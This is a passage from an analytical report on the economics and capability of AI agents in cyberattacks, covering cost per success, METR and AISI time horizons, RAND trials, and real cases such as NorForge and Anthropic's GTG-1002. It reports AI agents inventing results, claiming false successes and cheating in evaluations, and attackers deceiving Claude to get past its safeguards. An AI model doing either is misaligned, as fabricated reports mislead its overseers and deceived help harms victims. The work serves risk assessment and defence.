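The formula can also be misleading when the average success rate hides differences between targets. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts at $5 each. It might have a 10% chance against every target, or it might always succeed against one target in ten and never against the rest. An attacker who moves to a new target after each failure pays an average of $50 per success either way. An attacker who wants to break into one particular company also expects to pay $50 in the first case, but in the second he has a 90% chance of never succeeding, however much he spends. Since METR's repeated runs so often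 have the same outcome, real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Unreliable agents are therefore most useful to attackers who don't care which target they hit.

Cost per success can fall because attempts get cheaper or because they succeed more often. For example, a hypothetical agent that costs $20 a run and succeeds 1% of the time costs $2,000 per success. If the price falls to $2 a run and the success rate rises to 10%, each success costs $20, a hundredfold reduction. An evaluation that reported only success rates would show just a tenfold improvement.

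Cheaper models can therefore be more useful than stronger ones. In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, says that users can afford to give cheaper models more time, and that these models then overtake the best ones. He says this did not work half a year earlier because an open-source model would get lost on a long task. XBOW has an interest in the result because it sells automated security testing, but his explanation fits the arithmetic, since lower prices help much more once p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is no longer close to zero.

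Comparisons with human labour produce much larger savings. In a joint study by Irregular and the security company Wiz, agents solved nine of ten challenges modelled on real attacks. Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reports model costs of under $50 for work that would typically earn researchers close to $100,000. In more realistic conditions, costs doubled and performance fell. The comparison also favours AI, because the $100,000 is what people earn for finding flaws before criminals do, which a criminal would not necessarily have had to pay. The $50 is also incomplete, since Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* notes that cost per success excludes developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying any person involved.

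### The NorForge case

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge described a campaign that fits this pattern. He searched the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform that divides a problem among AI agents, and found about two dozen in malicious use. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, the most prolific hacker wrote in Chinese and gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters. From 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and succeeded with more than 100. When they found no weakness in one large company's public application, they looked for other systems connected to it and, after hours of trial and error, reported getting into one.

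Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. That is about $50 per breach. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites NorForge's report for an average cost of about $5 per task, including failed and abandoned ones, and a success rate of about 10%. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate (c/p) also gives $50.

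The match is less impressive than it looks, because the $50 and the $5 rest on the same kind of estimate of token use. As TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out, nobody has confirmed them from a bill. The 10% is an average across several groups of attackers with different tasks. For the Chinese-speaking hacker alone, 100 breaches in 1,200 attempts would be about 8%. NorForge's estimate also covers only tokens, not the hacker's time or any other equipment.

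The number of breaches is uncertain too. Reuters identified victims by reviewing the hacker's activity on Cairn, and some of them confirmed an incident. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack had reached a separate site that held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, and the engine manufacturer Cummins was still investigating. Other companies listed in the records did not reply, and iXBT reports that The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions. Agents sometimes report successes that never happened, so the true number may be lower than the number in the records. Reuters also could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any.

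Reuters reports that a successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. But *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET, gives just under 23 hours as the average for all attacks, and mentions one that ran for over five days. If Reuters is right, the successful intrusions alone took about 2,300 hours in total. The campaign had lasted only about three weeks, or 500 hours, so the hacker must have run several attacks at once.

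Despite these uncertainties, the case is good evidence that a low success rate need not stop a campaign. If the true cost were five times Fagerland's estimate and only half the recorded breaches were real, each real breach would still have cost about $500. The hacker's gains from the breaches are unknown.

### When failure has consequences

So far we have assumed that an attacker can fail any number of times. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and fails and ends the operation with probability d, for example because defenders close the way in or police arrest the attacker. Otherwise, he can try again. His chance of eventually succeeding, S, satisfies S = p + (1 − p − d)S, so S = p/(p + d).

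| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance that an attempt ends the operation (d) | Eventual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

If there is no chance of an attempt being detected, even a very unreliable agent succeeds eventually. If an attempt is much more likely to be detected than to succeed, extra attempts add almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success, and the attacker needs an agent that will succeed the first time.

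Detection can also make success much more expensive. If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and has probability d of being detected and ending the operation at a loss of L to the attacker, the expected cost per success is (c + dL)/p. For example, a $5 attempt with a 10% chance of success costs $50 per success. Adding a 1% chance of a loss worth $10,000 to the attacker, such as equipment he has to replace or time in prison, raises that to $1,050. Nearly all of this cost comes from the risk of being caught, so lower token prices would barely reduce it.

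An attacker can most easily keep retrying when there are many possible targets, as in the NorForge case. A shop that detects an intrusion may stop the attempt on its own site, but the other 1,199 sites are still targets. Irregular adds that failed cyberattacks often leave the target unchanged, that attackers are hard to identify, and that defenders have to pick out real threats from a lot of harmless traffic. Retrying is probably easy in much fraud too, since a person who ignores a deceptive message rarely prevents the sender from writing to someone else.

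The opposite case is a government attacking one well-defended system. Irregular notes that a failed attempt can alert the defenders, permanently close off the route or cause a political crisis. Physical attacks also usually allow few failures, and in a laboratory each failure uses up materials and days of work. An agent with a 10% success rate might be valuable to a thief who will steal from anyone but nearly useless to a spy who has one chance.

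Detection also weakens the argument that an agent can make up for mistakes by retrying, because each extra try gives defenders more to notice. In the 32-step attack, each try at a step has an 80% chance of success, and the agent can retry without limit. If one failed try in five ends the operation, each try has a 4% chance of ending it, and the chance of getting through a step is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.04), or about 95%. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then 21%. If only one failed try in twenty ends the operation, that chance is 67%. A test on a network with no defenders can show whether an agent recovers from mistakes, but not whether it would be caught before it recovered.

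Discovery does not always end an operation either. Fagerland began finding the Cairn panels around 2 October, but the agents were still attacking sites in the middle of the month. In the formula, d is the chance that somebody stops the attacker, which can be much smaller than the chance that somebody notices him.

### How quickly does success fall as tasks get longer?

METR's time horizons can be used to test the compounding argument, because they show how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), so the horizon works like a half-life. Under this rule, an agent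 with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord found that this rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He warned that the rule might not apply to other sets of tasks.

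Under the rule, an agent's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon, because setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5. The ratio METR measured on its original set of tasks is lower.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

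The first result is close enough to the prediction to attribute the difference to noise, as Ord did. The second is harder to attribute to noise, although estimates for a single model are uncertain. The gap also appears across other models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life rule predicts about three times.

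In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. It used a more flexible formula, 2^(−(t/h)^k), which reduces to his original half-life rule when k is 1. The best-fitting k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. When k is below 1, success falls off more slowly on long tasks than the half-life rule predicts, and agents do worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is closer to the 27 minutes that METR measured but still too high. Ord was puzzled that the estimated k for Claude Opus 4.5 was close to that of other agents, and suggested that there might be too little data on any one model.

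This revision implies that agents are more useful to attackers who can retry than the original rule suggested. The table shows how long a task an agent should complete at various success rates under each rule, as a multiple of its 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.4 |
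| 1% | 6.6 | 23 |

An attacker who accepts a one-in-ten success rate could therefore attempt tasks several times longer than the headline horizon. The bottom rows are extrapolations, though, and Ord warns that formulas that fit the data almost equally well give very different results for very short and very long tasks. Longer attempts also cost more, so an attacker may be able to afford a low success rate on short tasks but not on very long ones.

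Zhao disputes that the declining curve shows agents becoming more reliable as they work. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. Among long tasks, most successes will come from the easier ones, so the combined curve will flatten even though no agent becomes more reliable during a task. Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot be used to distinguish this from a failure rate that declines within a task. This matters to an attacker trying to get into one particular system, because if success depends mainly on the task, trying the same one again may achieve little.

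Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Double successes would be rarer than that if the failure rate fell during a task, and more common if it rose. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data sets, the rate appeared to rise for the five strongest models. In the newer set, the results depended on how METR had estimated the time humans need for each task. The test assumes, among other things, that longer tasks are not also harder per minute, which METR's data cannot confirm.

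*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also reports that failures become more frequent as a run continues and that performance can collapse within 16 steps the agent chooses for itself. If an attacker's agent deteriorates this way, several short attempts would work better than one long one, provided the attack can be finished in a short attempt or the agent can save its progress between attempts.

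### What a larger computing budget buys

An attacker can spend money on more attempts, longer attempts or improving the agent beforehand. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that most safety tests don't account for these options. They assumed an attacker had eight hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip, or the equivalent. Within that budget and without outside help, they improved an agent's results by more than 40% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which participants prove success by retrieving a hidden string. A 40% relative gain would take an agent from solving half the challenges to solving 70%. Because the results of hacking are easy to check, an attacker can keep the changes that helped.

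AISI and Irregular studied the effect of letting agents run for longer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the higher limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Models released since November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from errors. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain cost more.

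As the limit rises, cost per success should therefore fall at first, because very short attempts almost never succeed, and then rise as hopeless attempts use up more money. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult challenges. An attacker who wants the cheapest successes would stop each attempt near the point where cost per success is lowest, much earlier than an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do.

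AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, the short attempts would need 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. An attacker could make 25 short attempts with the tokens needed for one long attempt, and would have a 72% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. But if the long attempts succeed because the task needs more than 2 million tokens, no number of short attempts against the same target will succeed.

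The longest tasks seem to be of that kind. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the smallest number of tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for a week's work. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

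The token limit also changes the 80% horizon. On AISI's short hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A horizon measured on a small budget can therefore understate what a model would do for an attacker who allows more tokens, although METR's results suggest that larger budgets do not help with every software task.

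Extra computing power helps most on tasks where agents can check their own work. AISI saw large gains in hacking, programming and mathematics, but on a set of healthcare questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents on more general tasks in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results, partly because the agents could not tell which attempts had succeeded. Attackers could check the results themselves, but that takes time and skill.

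## Do agents outperform people with chatbots in cyberattack tests?

RAND gave the same hacking challenges to people with chatbots and to an agent. Almost nobody with a 2025 chatbot finished the harder challenges, while an agent running early-2026 models solved every challenge in under an hour. But the two studies differ in several ways, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from using an agent and how much from using a better model.

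### The trial with chatbots

The original study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial commissioned by AISI that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It tested 157 people, from novices to technical people with some background in cybersecurity. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Participants had eight hours for capture-the-flag challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

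The challenges made up three attack chains. AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants at any skill level completed a whole chain, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

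This is weak evidence that chatbots made no difference. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 40% of those without AI finished the easiest chain. An 18-point rise would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 40 points, which includes both no effect and a doubled completion rate. The harder chains are even less informative, because a chatbot could have helped people complete several more stages without anyone reaching the end. The times also cover only people who finished, so they may understate the time AI saved.

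Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give beginners enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. "Execution" uplift would be a boost across all the tasks. In a hypothetical chain of four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, about 6% of attempts succeed. If AI made the first stage certain, that would rise to only 12.5%, whereas raising the chance at every stage to 80% would bring it to 41%.

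Onboarding can still increase risk because it brings in people who would otherwise have given up, and some of them may learn the rest. But in the trial, AI did little to help such people complete the harder chains.

Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Without refusals, the same models would probably have saved them more time, though it's less clear that more people would have finished the harder chains.

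### The same challenges with an agent

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and model use cost less than $20 in total. A person stepped in only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

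RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that technically skilled people with chatbots had failed at. It also thinks complete beginners will soon be able to exploit many systems with known but unfixed flaws, if they can't already. Beginners used to depend on attack programs written by someone more skilled, but an agent can write and run them on request.

In one case, a model used progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning for owners who only partly clean up after an attack. It also means the runs weren't fully independent, so at least one run's time and cost are lower than they would have been on a fresh target.

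### Is the agent or the newer model responsible?

RAND's studies cover only two of the four combinations that a fair comparison needs.

| | Mid-2025 models | Early-2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a chatbot | RAND's trial | Not tested |
| Agent | Not tested | RAND's follow-up |

The newer models might have helped people a lot even as chatbots, or the older models might have solved the challenges if run as agents. Success might also have required both a newer model and running it as an agent.

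The follow-up also included no novices. RAND's own researchers ran the agent, and they knew that every challenge had a solution and what would count as one. Their help in restarting stuck processes probably matters least, because it takes no security expertise. But a novice might believe a false report of success or stop an agent that was on the right track, much as novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology tests seemed to reject good answers.

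SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company. It had 36 challenges and 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents. Experienced teams got much more done with agents, but less skilled teams did worse with them. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. Teams in the contest chose whether to use AI rather than being assigned at random, so the weaker teams that used it may have differed from those that didn't.

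To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign novices to five groups: no AI, an older model as a chatbot or as an agent, and a newer model as a chatbot or as an agent. Each person would get the same amount of time, a fresh copy of the target and no help from the researchers. If the two agent groups did equally well and both chatbot groups did badly, the use of an agent would explain the success. If only the two groups with the newer model did well, the model would explain it. If only the group with the newer agent did well, success would depend on both the newer model and its use as an agent.

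Almost nobody finished the hardest chains in the original trial, so such a trial could usually detect a rise in their completion rate from 5% to 60% with about 15 people per group. That is 75 people in total, less than half as many as RAND has already tested. Finding out whether agents help novices more than specialists would take more people.

Some tests have kept the model the same and changed only the software around it. Anthropic describes an experiment with six older models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. On their own, none completed a multistage attack on any network, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed even a single file. With a purpose-built attack toolkit, models succeeded on nine of the ten networks.

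A ranking by the American consultancy Booz Allen offers similar evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13, placing 15th of 18 models, while Claude Mythos came first with 80. But according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, pairing Sonnet 5 with attack software undermined the ranking.

The scaffold's effect may be shrinking, however. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers. On a set of programming tasks, better scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, but the gap had since begun to close. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the tasks too easy to show a difference.

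None of these experiments included a person with a chatbot. They show that better tools can matter as much as a more capable model, so the agent plausibly accounts for a good part of RAND's result, though the experiments don't show how large a part.

### The 32-step network attack

AISI's tests give a better picture of what agents can do alone, because AISI has run many models on the same simulated network. This cyber range, called "The Last Ones", contains about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from an initial survey to full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

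AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the first complete attack. The last two results in the table are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Model | Result over ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average, no complete attacks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 22 steps on average, 3 complete attacks |
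| GPT-5.5 | 3 complete attacks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 complete attacks |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts and about 26% to 88% for six, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be twice as reliable as the early one. However, the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. The range represents a network that controls industrial equipment, and the early version had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment.

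A small gain in reliability at each step could explain most of the difference. If all 32 steps are equally difficult, an agent that completes 30% of attacks gets through each step 96.3% of the time, including any retries, and one that completes 60% does so 98.4% of the time. An agent can therefore score only slightly higher on short tests while completing twice as many attacks.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, well above the 30 million that any complete attack had needed, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

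AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of a full 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not one of the strongest models.

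On shorter tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker might therefore use a cheap model for the easier stages of an attack and pay for a stronger one only where the cheap one gets stuck.

AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

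### How fast are agents improving at cyber tasks?

To measure the trend over a longer period, AISI uses a large set of separate, shorter hacking tasks. It estimates each model's 80% time horizon on these tasks and limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI's estimate of this horizon's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports separate estimates by Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks.

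| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, for models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, for models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Both organisations find that progress has sped up, which makes it less likely that the trend comes from one unusual set of tasks. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months also changes little when any single model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The exact rates are less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take a person eight hours or more.

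Those six tasks are now too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Both models beat the 4.7-month trend by a wide margin, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

The trend also depends on the token limit. AISI later found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An attacker who can pay for long runs may therefore gain capability faster than the published doubling times suggest.

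### From undefended to hardened networks

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not reliably execute long, multi-stage attacks. This is consistent with the results of an April 2025 contest described in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Teams of AI agents did about as well as human teams on the easy challenges, solving 19 of 20, but people did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps. AISI's results also support the judgement for the models available at the time, since Opus 4.6 completed only half of the 32 steps on average.

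Mythos Preview completed its first full attacks two months later. Succeeding in three attempts out of ten, or even six, is hardly reliable, so the judgement was still defensible in May. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly finishing the simulation on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

A stronger challenge to the judgement came in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much better security and no deliberately planted way in. Agents started without login details and had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

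| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that success on one range can reveal little about how a model will do on another. The model had led AISI's chart on the 32-step attack, where the designers had planted weaknesses for agents to find. On Zero Energy, the successful agents had to work out their own route. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

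The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of the network's standard protections. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The whole network was on the company's own premises, which is now unusual, and had no real users. A configuration error also let the agents reach protected systems without first taking over the outer ones. It is important to check how agents reach their goal in such tests, because AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

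But real networks can be easier to attack as well as harder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many working company networks. The NCSC also cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

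Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with the model's developer, reports similar results on long attacks. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% across ten long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten at least once. Irregular also set both models 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, again with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two probably use "hardened" to mean different things. AISI's agents had to get through a network with good security settings, whereas many of Irregular's challenges required finding a new flaw in up-to-date software.

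Given these results, the February 2026 judgement no longer holds for unmonitored networks. The best agents can now reliably complete long attacks on some of them for a few hundred dollars or less in model costs.

### Tests without active defenders

None of the RAND or AISI tests had people trying to stop the attack. RAND's targets were passive, and AISI's earlier ranges had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. An agent therefore did not need to hide its activity, as long as it could get past the automated protection.

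When defenders are present, speed affects an attack's chance of success as well as its cost. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting them out. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, would have a 45% chance of finishing before it is stopped. One that takes 42.6 hours, like GPT-6 Astra's, would have an 11% chance. Both models succeeded every time on an unwatched network, but on a watched one the faster model could be about four times as likely to succeed. This assumes that both agents are equally likely to be noticed in any given hour. A faster agent may set off more alarms, and a slower one could wait between steps to avoid notice.

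Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but note that these tests would cost more and that their results would depend on the defenders' skill. Researchers could account for defender skill by having human attackers face the same defenders as the agents. They could also randomly assign each attack to a watched or an unwatched copy of the network, and record the time from the first alarm to the defenders' response. That would show how much an agent's success depends on whether defenders are present to respond. Defenders could use AI too, so a fair test would include a group that did.

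The limited evidence on stealth suggests that agents are improving at it more slowly than at other cyberattack skills. In Irregular's short tests of evasion, the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra's success rate on long attacks was more than twice Sol's.

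## What do documented attacks show?

The agents in RAND's and AISI's tests faced no active defenders, but many organisations have them. Since late 2025, AI developers and security companies have described several real attacks in which agents did much of the work.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

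The group's scaffold divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. It kept records so the agents could continue over several days, and it ran attacks on several targets at once. The agents mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. The operators got Claude to cooperate by deceiving it about the purpose of the work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work in the attacks. People chose the targets and made a few decisions along the way: whether to go from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details to go deeper, and which data to take and keep.

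| Part of the attack | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying a target, breaking in and exploring | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes to review the results and approve what to take |

If a run takes four hours and needs ten minutes of a person's attention, one operator could in principle supervise 24 runs at once. The campaign therefore probably needed far less human time, and fewer people, than the same work done by hand. There is less reason to think it needed less skill, because the group was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it developed the scaffold itself. This case doesn't test Anthropic's prediction that less experienced groups could now potentially run similar attacks.

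Claude also invented some results. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check what it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the operators' time in the table includes this checking.

The estimate of 80–90% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which came several times a second at their peak. That speed is good evidence of automation, since no person could type so quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how much judgement the model exercised. Ordinary scanning software is also fast, and the group's own software tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

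Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so its estimate might leave out work on the scaffold or with other tools. After some break-ins, the group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and the estimate may leave out their work too. Claude's share of the whole espionage effort could therefore be well below 80%.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other security teams could look for in their own records. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several later cases.

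### A study of 832 banned accounts

GTG-1002 alone can't show how attackers usually use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The accounts it leaves out may have been less active or less closely investigated.

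Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a network. Some of the rest may never have got far enough into a network to need that help, so the low figure doesn't show that attackers prefer to do this work by hand.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas usually multiply factors like these, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Suppose each part were worth up to 33 points, and a criminal used Claude to write working malware but had not yet used it on anyone. He might get 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact. His total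 would be 60, rather than the zero that multiplying would give.

Calculating the score by addition keeps such cases visible to investigators, but it also means the score measures how concerning a case is rather than the attack's chance of success. It also doesn't measure uplift, because it has no baseline.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole rise only if a higher-risk account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, grew about 2.5-fold. That is a big change, but it could happen if investigators concentrated on the most serious cases.

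Changes in what people asked for suggest that some of the rise was real. Requests involving finding accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and those involving automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests involving tool development fell by 12%, and those involving phishing (deceptive messages used to steal information or gain access) fell by 8.6%. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, so attackers seem to have moved towards later stages of an attack without using a wider range of techniques. However, a change in which accounts investigators selected could produce the same pattern.

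An actor's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. This fits the idea that AI can replace skill, but it doesn't show that skilled and unskilled attackers succeed equally often. The most skilled attackers may also be missing from the data, either because they avoided detection or because they didn't use Claude.

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, and their risk scores were no different from those of accounts that used only the chatbot. These scores don't show whether agents are more dangerous than chatbots, because someone can use Claude Code just to write a piece of malware and then do everything else by hand. To compare them, researchers would need to know how much of the attack each person delegated.

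### Why GTG-1002 received the highest score

Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of the difference may come from the scoring method, which weights such techniques heavily. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

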